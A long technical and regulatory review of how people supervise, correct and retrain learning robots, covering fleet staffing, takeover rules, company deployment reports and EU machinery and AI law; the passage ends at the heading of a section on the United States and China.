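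Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the system by hand for a short period on each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Air traffic controllers face the same loss of skill. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* presents a system that estimates a controller's alertness from brain activity and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation to match. With robots, the teacher could more simply steer some ordinary runs, which would also provide fresh demonstrations. This would reduce output somewhat, and easy runs would not prepare people for rare failures.

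### Measuring and training teachers

The tunnel study suggests that selecting teachers by asking how confident they are would not work. Among the 19 people who answered the question, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average on a scale from 1 to 10, experienced participants at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2. An employer with a legal duty to use competent staff would learn little from such ratings.

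Jiang, Sikka and colleagues review other ways to measure skill. Most systems classify people once, using a test beforehand, and the result may not reflect how they perform later. In 2013, Lewis, Tastan and Sukthankar tried to identify skill from people's behaviour as they steered a robot, using measures such as completion time and how often they gave commands. The robot then took over more of the work in areas where the person was weak, but the system did not account for people getting better with practice.

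Another approach is to rate teachers by how few interactions they need to teach the robot a task. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues warn that this can reward low standards. If the teacher also decides when the robot has learned the task, someone who accepts sloppy work will seem fast and effective.

The scores from the Q-OIL study avoid that problem because they don't depend on the teacher's opinion. But they require a reference policy that can already do the task. A company could use the scores to test new staff on a task its robots have mastered, but it would have to assume that the results carry over to tasks the robots still need to learn.

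Training people has received less attention than measuring how well they do. In a 2020 pilot study, Sakr and colleagues trained people to teach a robot by moving its arm, and in 2014 Cakmak and Takayama examined how instructional materials affect people's teaching. Both studies concern demonstrations, but an operator who intervenes also has to learn how a particular policy tends to fail, which changes with every round of retraining. Participants in the BlenDAgger study practised the task only twice with each method beforehand, so their poor corrections may reflect inexperience more than what people can learn in a month.

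Jiang, Sikka and colleagues suggest adapting the robot instead of trying to make every operator behave like an expert. A robot could estimate a person's skill from how they respond, then give novices more guidance and interrupt experts less. Estimating skill this way would need care, because hesitation can be a sign of inexperience or of good judgment.

### Tools for people who are not robot specialists

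Easier tools could let people who know a job well teach it to a robot. MIT researchers built a handheld attachment with a camera and force sensors that fits onto the end of a robot arm. A person can steer the robot with a joystick, move the arm by hand, or take the tool off and do the task directly while the system records the movement (MIT, *New tool gives anyone the ability to train a robot*, 2025).

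*Versatile Demonstration Interface* (2024), the paper behind the tool, reports a test in which volunteers it describes as manufacturing experts tried all three methods on two factory tasks, pressing pegs into holes and rolling a dough-like material around a rod. They generally preferred to detach the tool and do the job themselves, but they saw uses for the other methods, such as steering from a distance when the material is toxic. The test does not show that people without manufacturing experience can train a robot.

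The method the volunteers liked best is also poorly suited to interventions, because a person can't stop a moving arm from knocking over a cup by detaching its tool. A factory might therefore collect its first demonstrations from people who know the job, but still need someone who can take over with a joystick or guide the arm by hand.

Other new tools also focus on giving instructions or recording movements. Chu's *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (2026) describes FLEX, which lets a robot follow a person's explicit instructions and draw broader conclusions from them. ABC News' *MIT researchers channel AI to turn hand gestures into robot training data* (2026) describes another MIT project, which uses an ultrasound wristband to capture the movement of muscles and tendons. Tools like these may make it easier to show a robot what to do, but supervising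 it also requires someone to notice when it is about to do something else.

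## How are takeover rules set in factories and warehouses?

In most experiments with corrections, one person supervises one robot and has little else to do. Companies can rarely afford this, because a robot that needs its own full-time supervisor saves no labour. One person therefore supervises several robots, sometimes from another city, and output falls whenever a robot stops. The takeover rules also have to specify which robot gets help first and when the robots start using what they learned from a correction.

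### How many robots one person can cover

Suppose each robot needs help once every 20 minutes. Helping takes one minute, and the person needs another half minute to switch to the robot and work out what has gone wrong. Each robot takes up 1.5 minutes of the person's time in every 20, so 13 robots take up 19.5 minutes.

This calculation assumes that requests never overlap. In practice, some do, and a robot that needs help while the person is busy has to wait. The table gives results from a standard queueing model in which each robot works for an average of 20 minutes between requests and each request takes an average of 1.5 minutes. Both times vary randomly, with exponential distributions.

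| Robots per person | Average wait for the person | Time each robot spends working | Time the person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 93% | 7% |
| 5 | 31 seconds | 91% | 34% |
| 10 | 1 minute 42 seconds | 86% | 65% |
| 13 | 3 minutes | 82% | 80% |
| 20 | 9 minutes 10 seconds | 65% | 98% |

With 13 robots, the person is busy only 80% of the time, because robots in the queue make no new requests. But each robot waits three minutes on average for one minute of help. Going from 10 robots to 20 raises total output by only about half.

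Real queues can be longer than the model predicts, because it treats the robots as independent. Robots that run the same policy have the same weaknesses, so they may all request help in the same hour when a supplier changes its packaging.

### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots on the ring-threading task. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game and interrupted it only when a robot signaled for help. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and instead watched all three robots and decided when to step in. Each session lasted 350 time steps.

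| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Teacher actions | Steps each robot spent waiting | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 38 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 37 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 26 | 33.0 |

The robots completed 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 with HG-DAgger, which required people to watch all the robots themselves. Participants also found ThriftyDAgger less frustrating and less mentally demanding. Hoque and colleagues suspect that people struggled to follow three robots at once.

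Letting robots request help does not by itself produce this benefit. SafeDAgger's robots requested help 22 times per session and completed the fewest tasks. The study was small and used simulated robots, so a dropped ring did no damage. The robots also needed a lot of help by commercial standards. Even with ThriftyDAgger, the person spent about half of the session controlling a robot, so six such robots would have taken up all of their time.

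### Remote help and hands on site

A remote operator can steer a robot's arm but cannot pick up a cup that has rolled under the table. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore split the work between two people, who together covered twelve robots during training.

The floor operator watches the robots on site, puts objects back in place, and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs a takeover. The teleoperator stays in one place wearing a virtual-reality headset, which the system switches to that robot's cameras. Zhai and colleagues write that training a skilled teleoperator often takes weeks or months, so they did not want the teleoperator to spend time walking between robots.

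A vision-language model can also request a takeover. It learns from the camera images recorded when the floor operator pressed the key, with images from normal operation as counterexamples. If the operator tends to press the key late, the model will probably request takeovers late too.

After training, the robots succeeded in 80–95% of runs on four tasks, with 1.7 to 4.2 times the throughput of the original policy. Software also removed the robots' mistakes from the training data, so these results do not show how much the division of labour contributed.

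### What a robot should do while it waits

An arm above a table can usually stop and keep its grip, but one above a moving belt may have to move clear first because the parcels keep coming. The robot should also delete any movements it has planned, since the scene may have changed by the time someone hands back control. Zhai and colleagues' software does this at every takeover and locks the robot while the floor operator rearranges the scene. This lock is separate from a protective stop by a certified safety system.

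Some robots can set a problem item aside and keep working. Plus One Robotics, which makes vision software for parcel-picking robots, developed a rule of this kind for carriers such as DHL. When a robot picks up two parcels by mistake, the conveyor runs backwards and drops them into a reject bin. An employee sorts them by hand while the robot picks the next parcel. This works because one parcel does not depend on another, whereas a robot halfway through folding a box has to wait or abandon the box.

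The rules also need to limit how long a robot waits for help. With 20 robots per person in the queueing model, the average wait is over nine minutes, and some waits are much longer. A sensible rule would be to call someone on site if no remote operator has answered after a few minutes.

### Which robot gets help first

Companies including Amazon, Nimble and Plus One were already using remote people to help their robots by 2022, according to Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*. The researchers developed a set of rules for sharing a small group of people among many robots that use the same policy. At every time step, a program does the following:

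1. It gives each robot a priority score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.
2. It keeps each person with their current robot until a minimum time has passed, so that people do not jump back and forth.
3. After that, it leaves the person there if the robot still has high priority.
4. It sends anyone who is free to the robot with the highest score that nobody is helping.

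Their preferred scoring rule gives first priority to robots that have already failed and need a reset, then to robots in unfamiliar situations (measured by disagreement within an ensemble), and then to robots with a high estimated risk of failing. At the start of training, the program delays resetting failed robots because a poor policy would soon fail again, and people's time is better spent steering other robots and producing training data.

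Hoque, Chen and colleagues measure success by the return on human effort:

ROHE = (M / N) · R / (1 + H)

M is the number of people, N the number of robots, R the total reward, and H the total time people spend helping. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and H was measured in hundreds of time steps. If 10 people help 100 robots for 9,900 steps in total and the robots complete 1,000 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 1,000 / 100 = 1. The measure leaves out time spent waiting for requests, and it includes damage only if the reward does.

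In simulations with 100 robots and 10 trained programs acting as the people, robots completed more tasks during training under this rule than under the alternatives, and the return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. The resulting policies then ran for another 10,000 steps as a test, during which the programs only reset robots that had failed.

| Simulated task | No corrections | Random order | Unfamiliar, then failed | Failed, then unfamiliar, then at risk | Teacher program |
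|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 0 | 746 | 618 | 771 | 894 |
| Walking on four legs | 33 | 207 | 257 | 257 | 293 |
| Turning a cube in a robotic hand | 70 | 7,360 | 3,032 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

Helping robots in random order produced the best policy on the hand task and came close to the best on the two-legged task. The order that gets the most work done immediately may therefore not provide the best training data. This may be because random selection includes states in which the robot is wrong but the models in its ensemble agree, which a rule based on disagreement would skip.

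Adding people helped less and less. With one person for 100 robots, the robots failed faster than the person could reset them. Ten people gave the best return on the walking tasks, and the robots completed hardly more tasks with 50 people than with 25. Very short and very long minimum times both lowered the return.

In a test with four real robot arms pushing blocks and two of the researchers helping, the preferred rule won by only a small margin. Disagreement was a weaker signal with real people, who may choose any of several equally good pushes. Hoque, Chen and colleagues also assume that people can switch between robots without delay and understand the situation immediately, so the half minute of switching drops out of the staffing calculation.

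Helping failed robots first is better for output than for safety. In these simulations, a robot in an unfamiliar or risky state keeps moving under its own policy if nobody is free to help, while a failed robot stands still and does no further harm. A workplace that uses this order should therefore make every robot stop when it requests help, so that a long queue only delays work.

### What companies report

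Company accounts of working robots vary widely in detail. Plus One Robotics' *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop* gives response times for its remote service. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by its partners Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, and Weave, whose robots fold laundry. AGIBOT (2026) announced a deployment at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. The Robot Report's *Reimagine Robotics emerges from stealth with robots that 'learn on the job'* (2026) describes a start-up whose customers teach the robots themselves.

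| Company and job | What triggers help | Who answers | How fast | Do corrections train the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus One, parcels | Low confidence | Remote staff | About 10 seconds | Yes, after selection |
| Ultra, packing orders | The model "stumbles"; no rule given | Remote team | Not stated | Yes |
| Weave, laundry | Not stated | Remote specialists | Not stated | Weave's data does; corrections not mentioned |
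| AGIBOT, tablets | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reimagine, several jobs | A worker sees a mistake | The worker | On the spot; no time given | Yes |

#### Choosing a parcel in six seconds

Plus One's remote staff, called crew chiefs, look at an image from the robot and mark the parcel it should pick next, or click "Empty" if nothing is left. They do not steer the arm. Each response takes about six seconds, and sending the image takes another four. Before the company introduced remote help, someone had to walk to the robot, which took minutes.

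One crew chief can cover 20 or more robots, according to Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*. If each request takes six seconds, a person can answer at most ten a minute, or one from each of 20 robots every two minutes. Each robot makes at least 25 picks a minute, so the person would be fully occupied if about 2% of picks needed help. The rate has to be well below that to keep queues short.

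In Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*, Plus One chief executive Erik Nieves says the company deliberately leaves some interventions out of the training data. If a box bursts open, for example, a robot could learn to put each loose item on the conveyor, but the sorting machines further along can only handle parcels.

The company has also tried using AI to do some of the crew chiefs' work. It gathered 6,000 cases that had been difficult for its robots and had one model outline the objects and another choose between them. The system chose the same parcel as the crew chief less than 30% of the time. Experienced crew chiefs judged 80% of its choices acceptable, but people's choices lead to a successful first pick more than 95% of the time. The system took three to seven seconds to respond on average, and sometimes up to 22. Plus One decided not to let it direct robots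 by itself, and is exploring whether it could suggest answers to the crew chiefs. People would still watch for rare faults such as torn belts.

#### A shift at 96.4% autonomy

Ultra reports that a robot packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy but does not define the figure. Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time. If Ultra does the same, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift.

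Even then, the figure alone is not enough to calculate how many robots one person could cover, because that also depends on how long each intervention lasts. If each lasted a minute and switching took half a minute, the robot would need about 26 minutes of a person's time per shift, so one person could cover 18 such robots. If the same total intervention time were split into six-second interventions, there would be 173 of them, and with the same switching time one person could cover fewer than five robots.

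Weave's remote specialists intervene to make sure the laundry is folded presentably. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in its model's initial training, interventions per load fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%.

#### Tablets at Longcheer

AGIBOT began a pilot with Longcheer in 2025. *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (Payne, 2025) reports that the company's robots use reinforcement learning on the factory floor and can learn new skills within tens of minutes. In April 2026, AGIBOT announced that its robots were loading tablets into testing equipment and removing them on a mass-production line. It reported a success rate above 99%, more than 140 hours of cumulative operation, and "minimal human intervention", but did not say how often people stepped in.

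The news agency AAP carried a version of the announcement with a success rate above 99.9%. At the reported 3,000 units per shift, someone would have to respond to 30 failures if the failure rate were 1%, but only three if it were 0.1%.

The output figures are also hard to interpret. A robot that handles one tablet every 19 to 20 seconds would handle about 185 an hour, but AGIBOT reports up to 310. The higher figure may count several robots, or more than one tablet per operation. In July, the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) described a run by eight AGIBOT robots at Longcheer from June 23 to 28 as "prototype validation", which suggests the partners were still testing.

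#### Teaching by the people who do the job

Reimagine's customers show a robot what to do, watch it try, and correct it. The worker on site already knows the job and, unlike a remote operator, can see the whole workspace. One customer uses the robots to tend 3D printers overnight, but the company does not explain who would respond if a robot got stuck then.

People remain close to other factory robots too. Lou Lingtong, general manager of the sewing-robot company Aitu, told Xinhua that humanoid robots can do individual jobs well but cannot run a whole production process without people (*China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026).

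Of these accounts, only Plus One's gives the number of robots per person. None gives the threshold at which a robot asks for help, the number of times a robot should have asked but did not, or the longest wait for help. Without this information, a buyer cannot tell whether a low intervention rate comes from a good policy or from a robot that rarely asks.

### When a correction reaches the robot

A correction helps the robot only after engineers update its policy. They can do this after a shift, after a round of data collection, or while the operator is still working, and the timing affects how much they can check the new policy before the robot uses it.

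Plus One has to agree on a time with each customer before it installs a new model, and some newer models do not run on its seven-year-old hardware. This delays improvements but leaves time for tests.

Many research systems work in rounds, as RECAP does. Zhai and colleagues describe one version in which engineers wait for a full batch of new data and train on it together with everything from earlier rounds. In another, training starts as soon as enough data has arrived. To protect existing skills, the second version multiplies each example's effect on training by

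e^(−loss/τ)

where the loss measures how badly the policy predicts the action and τ sets how cautious the update is. With τ = 1, an example with a loss of 0.5 keeps 61% of its effect, while one with a loss of 3 keeps only 5%. An unusual recovery therefore changes the policy very little at first and gains influence as the policy gets better at it.

#### New versions during a session

In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) update the whole policy while the operator is still supervising the robot. Their system produces a new version after every five successful runs and installs it only between runs, so the policy never changes mid-movement. Each session took less than an hour on eight high-end graphics processors.

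The system labels each series of actions as coming from the person or the policy, trains the policy on both, and always sets the label to "person" when the policy runs. When inserting a screwdriver bit, the policy completed 80% of the task's steps on average, compared with 65% without the labels. The training session for that task included 41 successful runs, or about 22 minutes of movement, and the person was in control for 48 seconds of that time.

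Gu and colleagues also kept the original policy fixed while collecting data for the same length of time, then retrained it. The results were similar: over 20 test runs per task, continuous updating did equally well on one task, completed one more run on each of two others, and completed two more on the last. The main advantage of continuous updating is that the policy improves during the session.

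#### A small correction on top of a fixed policy

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave the large policy unchanged and train a small module that adjusts its actions:

action = policy's action + correction

The module updates after each run in which a human takes over. A quarter of each training batch comes from the most recent of these runs, so new corrections take effect quickly.

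Guo and colleagues found that the module must not receive the policy's proposed action as an input. If it does, it can subtract that action, which leaves it to learn the whole task from a handful of corrections. In a simulated task, the original policy succeeded in 57.5% of runs. Adding the module raised this to 95%, but giving the module the proposed action as well lowered it to 40%.

On a real robot arm that plugged three kinds of connector into sockets, two hours of human work raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the policy with HG-DAgger on the same amount of human work raised it to only 20.0%. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the advantage over HG-DAgger is fairly clear.

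Like Sirius, the method treats any action the operator doesn't interrupt as acceptable, including mistakes the robot makes while the operator is busy with another robot.

### Why a new policy needs new checks

Further training can make a robot worse. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid to restock bags of chips in a replica supermarket, then used two rounds of RECAP to improve it.

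| Policy | Success in 50 attempts | Average time per bag | Most bags in a row without a manual reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 32% | 24.3 seconds | 4 |
| After round 1 | 42% | 22.4 seconds | 1 |
| After round 2 | 22% | 21.1 seconds | 1 |

The first gain could be chance, but the drop in round 2 is more convincing. A manager who looked only at the time per bag would have seen steady improvement. The robot had also stopped returning to its starting position after each bag, because the value function gave a higher value to the finished shelf than to the movements needed to start again.

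The researchers suspect that the robot's own runs had crowded out the human demonstrations in the training data. Their novelty monitor supports this, since it showed that the new policies had moved away from the states in the demonstrations. But the combined data, which included the robot's own runs, still covered the states the new policies visited well. A monitor fitted to the combined data could therefore fail to flag these states as novel while the success rate fell by half.

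ThriftyDAgger's budget rule has a related problem: if a worse policy spends more time in risky states, the threshold for risk rises too.

Very frequent policy updates leave no time to recalibrate the alarm threshold. A conformal threshold that limits false alarms to 10% needs at least nine successful runs with the current policy, but Gu and colleagues' system replaces each version after about five. This is acceptable because a person watches throughout and the robot does not have to ask for help. If the robot decides when to ask, engineers should install new versions less often and first test how each one runs without human help.

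Guo and colleagues' approach leaves the large policy unchanged, so a monitor that uses the policy's internal features does not need retraining. But the added corrections lead the robot into different states, so engineers still have to check the threshold.

Large fleets need a record of which policy version each robot is running, because a takeover threshold calibrated for one version may be wrong for another. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies learning across 96 robots, where robots on the same task can run different versions of a shared policy as training continues.

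Sharing data between robots also makes updates arrive sooner. *SOP* (2026) tested one, two and four robots and found that training sped up roughly in proportion to their number. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trained a single policy on runs and interventions from 16 two-armed robots and reached 95% average success across eight tasks. But a bad update gives every robot that installs it the same new faults, so it is safer to try a new version on one or two robots first.

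### What an intervention rate hides

Companies often use the intervention rate to show that their robots are improving, but the rate depends partly on the work the robots get. Suppose a robot needs help with 1% of ordinary parcels and 10% of awkward ones, and half its parcels are awkward. Its overall rate is 5.5%. Later, the robot gets worse and needs help with 1.5% of ordinary parcels and 12% of awkward ones, but only 5% of its parcels are now awkward. Its overall rate falls to about 2%, so it appears to have improved.

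The rate also counts a click on the right parcel the same as a takeover that stops an arm from hitting someone, so it would fall if there were ten fewer clicks and one more near miss.

Companies may count different events as interventions. Plus One told Robotics and Automation News (2026) that engineers should design a robot to run for at least an hour before it needs human intervention. If that included remote requests that take six seconds to answer, one person could in theory handle 600 robots, so the company probably means more serious stoppages. The rate for remote help may also exclude work done on site, such as emptying a reject bin.

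Gu and colleagues treat the intervention rate as a measure of the person's workload and test the robot's ability separately, without help. They calculate the rate only from successful runs, so a run that failed despite a long intervention does not count. The operator may also have become better at helping during the session.

Pressure to reduce interventions can further distort the intervention rate. According to Nieves, one person can cover more robots if each intervention is shorter or the robots make fewer requests. Better policies reduce requests, but so does raising the threshold for asking for help. Staff whose managers judge them by the rate may also hesitate to step in when they are unsure. If they don't step in, a robot trained with Sirius or with Guo and colleagues' method learns from the actions they doubted.

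A company could check for this by having someone review a random sample of runs in which nobody intervened and count how often help was needed. It could report those missed cases next to the intervention rate, broken down by task type and severity.

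## What do safety standards and law require of a robot that keeps learning?

Safety standards and laws deal almost entirely with a factory robot's certified safety system, which protects people. This system consists of sensors, switches and simple controllers that can stop the motors whatever the learned policy outputs. A separate, learned layer can also stop the robot and call a person when the policy seems likely to fail, but its purpose is to protect the task.

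### Why a request for help cannot protect people

Most learned monitors do not measure danger to people, and they miss many task failures. Safety systems have to meet a much stricter requirement, a limit on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Robots are commonly required to meet performance level d of ISO 13849-1, which allows less than one such failure per million hours. Engineers could hardly show this by testing alone, because to be 95% sure they would need about three million hours, or 340 years, without a failure. Instead, they use duplicated circuits with known failure rates and check that a single fault cannot disable the system. They have no comparable method for a neural network with billions of parameters.

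A watching teacher reacts too slowly to be the only protection. Suppose an arm moves at 250 mm per second, which is slow for a factory robot, and the teacher needs two seconds to react, like the Sirius operator. The arm travels 0.5 metres before it begins to brake. At 1 metre per second, it travels 2 metres. A safety controller that reacts in a tenth of a second cuts these distances to 2.5 and 10 centimetres.

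The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, also rules out relying on the teacher alone. It treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, so having someone ready to press the stop button does not make up for a missing guard. Manufacturers must also keep the strain on operators as low as possible, which includes avoiding the kind of lengthy, concentrated monitoring that human-gated control requires.

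### Taking over under ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 of the 2025 edition treats the robot as an "incomplete machine" (ISO, 2025). An arm has no particular job until someone adds a gripper, a workpiece and a program. Part 2 covers the complete application and the cell around it, so it is more relevant to hazards that depend on what a policy does. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2011 edition required a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20.

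Takeover rules depend on where the person is. ANSI, the US standards institute, lists three operating modes: manual (for teaching), automatic and remote. A selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, allows only one mode at a time.

A teacher who steps inside the fence to correct the arm uses manual mode. The robot then normally moves at no more than 250 mm per second, and only while the teacher holds a three-position switch, called an enabling device, in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm, because a startled person may do either. When someone works with a guard open or a protective device switched off, the Machinery Regulation similarly allows dangerous movements only while the person holds a control, and only under conditions of reduced risk. Every other mode must be disabled.

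Some takeover controls in research systems let the robot keep moving when released, whereas an enabling device stops it. In PHIL, the operator holds a trigger to take over and releases it to return control of the arm to the policy. If a startled operator drops the controller, the arm continues under the policy the operator had just overruled. A factory could still use such a trigger for corrections, but anyone within reach of the arm would need a separate enabling device.

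#### Keeping a distance

In automatic mode, a safety system can slow or stop the robot as someone approaches. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document that Machine Design says is now part of ISO 10218. The distance at which the robot must start to stop is roughly

S = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + B + M

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, B is its braking distance, and M is a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms.

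Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the safety margin is 0.2 metres. If the safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the required separation distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 metres. If a teacher with a two-second reaction time had to trigger the stop instead, the distance would be 3.68 + 2.00 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 6.03 metres, more than most robot cells have room for.

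A robot needs more distance from people if its policy learns to work faster than its human teachers, as HIL-SERL's policies did. The safety system has to measure or cap the robot's speed, because the robot may no longer move as it did in the demonstrations.

Some robots may touch people if the force and pressure stay below the limits for each part of the body. What the robot is holding also matters, because a push that is harmless with a rounded gripper could injure someone if the robot is holding a screwdriver it has learned to pick up.

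#### Taking over from another room

According to IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, Part 2 has a new section on local control, remote control and a "single point-of-control". The Machinery Regulation similarly requires that using one control station blocks the others, except for their stop buttons. Without such a rule, a teleoperator could start the arm while a colleague on the floor was reaching for a dropped cup. Plus One's crew chiefs are less likely to cause this kind of accident because they never steer the arm.

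### Who may restart the robot

The way work resumes depends on what stopped the robot.

| Type of stop | What triggers it | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Request for help | The learned monitor | The teacher or the software returns control to the policy |
| Normal stop | An operator | An operator starts the robot again |
| Protective stop | The safety system | Someone restarts the robot, or it restarts by itself if that creates no danger |
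| Emergency stop | A person in an emergency | Someone releases the button, which only permits a restart, and then starts the robot |

The 2025 edition added the normal stop. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety company, the robot should not drop its load during this stop, and people should have less reason to misuse the emergency stop. Someone teaching the robot who sees its arm heading for the wrong shelf needs a normal stop.

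Under the Machinery Regulation, an operator must be able to check from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone. Otherwise, the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal before it starts, early enough for people to leave the zone or prevent the start. A remote operator who sees only the gripper camera's view cannot make this check, so the cell needs sensors that detect people.

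The rule also limits what learned software can decide. AutoIntervene can end a correction after the policy produces a series of acceptable plans, but the rule would not allow a restart after a protective stop on that basis.

### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Sellers may continue to supply machines lawfully placed on the market before that date. The Regulation does not cover machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so many experiments with robots that learn fall outside it.

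The regulation has special requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and someone must keep the data for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

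Engineers can enforce a movement space with a fixed boundary, like the box that Teegavarapu and colleagues put around their robot arm. The task is harder to define. A robot that only loads tablets into a tester has a clear task, but a VLA that follows any written instruction does not. A safety controller cannot easily detect when such a robot has started doing something else.

The records concern the safety system, so they don't have to show when a learned monitor should have asked for help but didn't. Manufacturers must also provide for a log of safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. Neither record has to include the version of a policy that only performs the task and has no safety function. Both are kept only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the regulation, so these provisions give an injured worker no right to them.

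The regulation does not specify how to correct a machine, so a takeover or a return to an earlier policy might count. It does prohibit the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, even during a learning phase. The robot may learn a new way to pick up a cup, but its learning must not raise its speed limit or shrink its protected zone.

Where relevant, such machines must also communicate what they will do and why. The coloured lines in PHIL's headset show the gripper's planned path, but not the reason for it.

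#### Does a frozen policy count?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also those that engineers train beforehand and then leave unchanged. Many robots that learn from corrections fall between the two, because their policy stays fixed during each shift and changes between shifts.

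The answer also affects who has to check the machine. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess a self-evolving system if it uses machine learning to perform a safety function. This would apply to a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the arm, but not to a policy that only packs boxes, even if it learned every day.

Four industry associations asked to delay the outside assessment of learned safety functions by at least 24 months, partly because the meaning of the requirement was unclear. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that the assessment is crucial for safe operation. The associations had dropped the request by March 2026 without giving a reason, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

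Official guidance is still incomplete. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported on 11 November 2026 that the Commission had released four chapters of its guide, including one on cybersecurity and control systems. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions, and the explanations for autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding.

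#### A legal duty to alert the supervisor

The Machinery Regulation comes close to requiring autonomous mobile machines, such as a robot that drives around a warehouse, to request help. If such a machine has a remote supervisor, it must alert that person when an unforeseen or dangerous situation that needs intervention occurs or is about to occur. It must not operate while the supervisory function is off.

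The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. To do any of these, the supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices must be working. Steering an arm to show it how to free a stuck box goes beyond this role, so a company would need a separate remote control, which has its own requirements. Remote-controlled mobile machines must stop automatically in cases such as the driver losing control or a regular confirmation signal not arriving in time.

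The machine's control system must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. The law therefore separates human help from safety protection, at least for mobile machines.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Two rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024 are especially relevant to takeovers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, notice problems and interrupt them. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

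Neither article now applies directly to AI in machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which only a few articles apply to high-risk systems. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the move as a late amendment that was long contentious.

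| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in other products, and the latest date for the matching machinery requirements |

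The matching requirements have to reflect the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, so manufacturers will have to build high-risk systems that people can oversee. The list in the Digital Omnibus leaves out Article 26, which contains the specific duty to choose competent overseers. Employers still have to train workers under general EU rules on work equipment, but those rules do not address whether someone can recognise a failing policy or steer a gripper to correct an error.

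Most learned policies for handling objects will probably not be high-risk. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and the law also requires an outside assessment. According to the Digital Omnibus, automation alone is not a safety function, but safety components include parts whose malfunction would endanger people. That could cover a policy that swings a heavy arm. Still, an ordinary robot arm without a learned safety function needs no outside assessment. For AI that is not high-risk, companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee a particular level.

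Trade union officials criticised the change in August 2026. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, with no record to show the driver why. They argue that worker safeguards will remain unsettled until August 2028, and that the technical standards manufacturers may use in the meantime cannot add protections that the law lacks.

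High-risk AI in other products is delayed to the same date. The rules on self-evolving machines and learned safety functions start in January 2027, so the gap is only partial. The omission of Article 26 could matter for longer, because it will continue after 2028 unless lawmakers add a similar duty.

### The United States and China

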